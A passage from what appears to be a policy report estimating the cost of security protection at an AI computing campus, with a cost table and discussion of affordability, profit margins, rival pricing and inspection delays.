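| Escorts and higher pay, with planning | 44 | 44 |
| Overrun of 20% or 60% | 64 | 191 |
| Two months' delay without servers, or six months' with them | 36 | 514 |
| Loss of 1% or 5% of computing | 79 | 395 |
| Total | 771 | 1,692 |
| Share of annual cost | 9% | 20% |

A company that expects the project to go well can make a strong case that the cost of protection is small. The campus's annual cost could vary by several billion dollars depending on how long the accelerators last, and an owner who accepts that uncertainty can hardly call protection unaffordable at 9% of the annual cost. A company with five such campuses could also keep its protected models at one of them, which would reduce protection to less than 2% of its spending on all five.

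The best argument for calling protection a major cost is its effect on profit. If a company sells computing for 10% more than it costs to provide, the reference campus earns $850 million a year, and protection would take nine-tenths of that even if everything went well. A rival that skipped protection could keep its prices unchanged. AI companies may earn much more than 10% on their best models, but a six-month wait would also do the most harm there, because those are the models they most want to release before anyone else. A rule that applied to every company at once would remove the rival's price advantage, at least within one country, but it would not shorten the wait if they all had to queue for the same inspectors.
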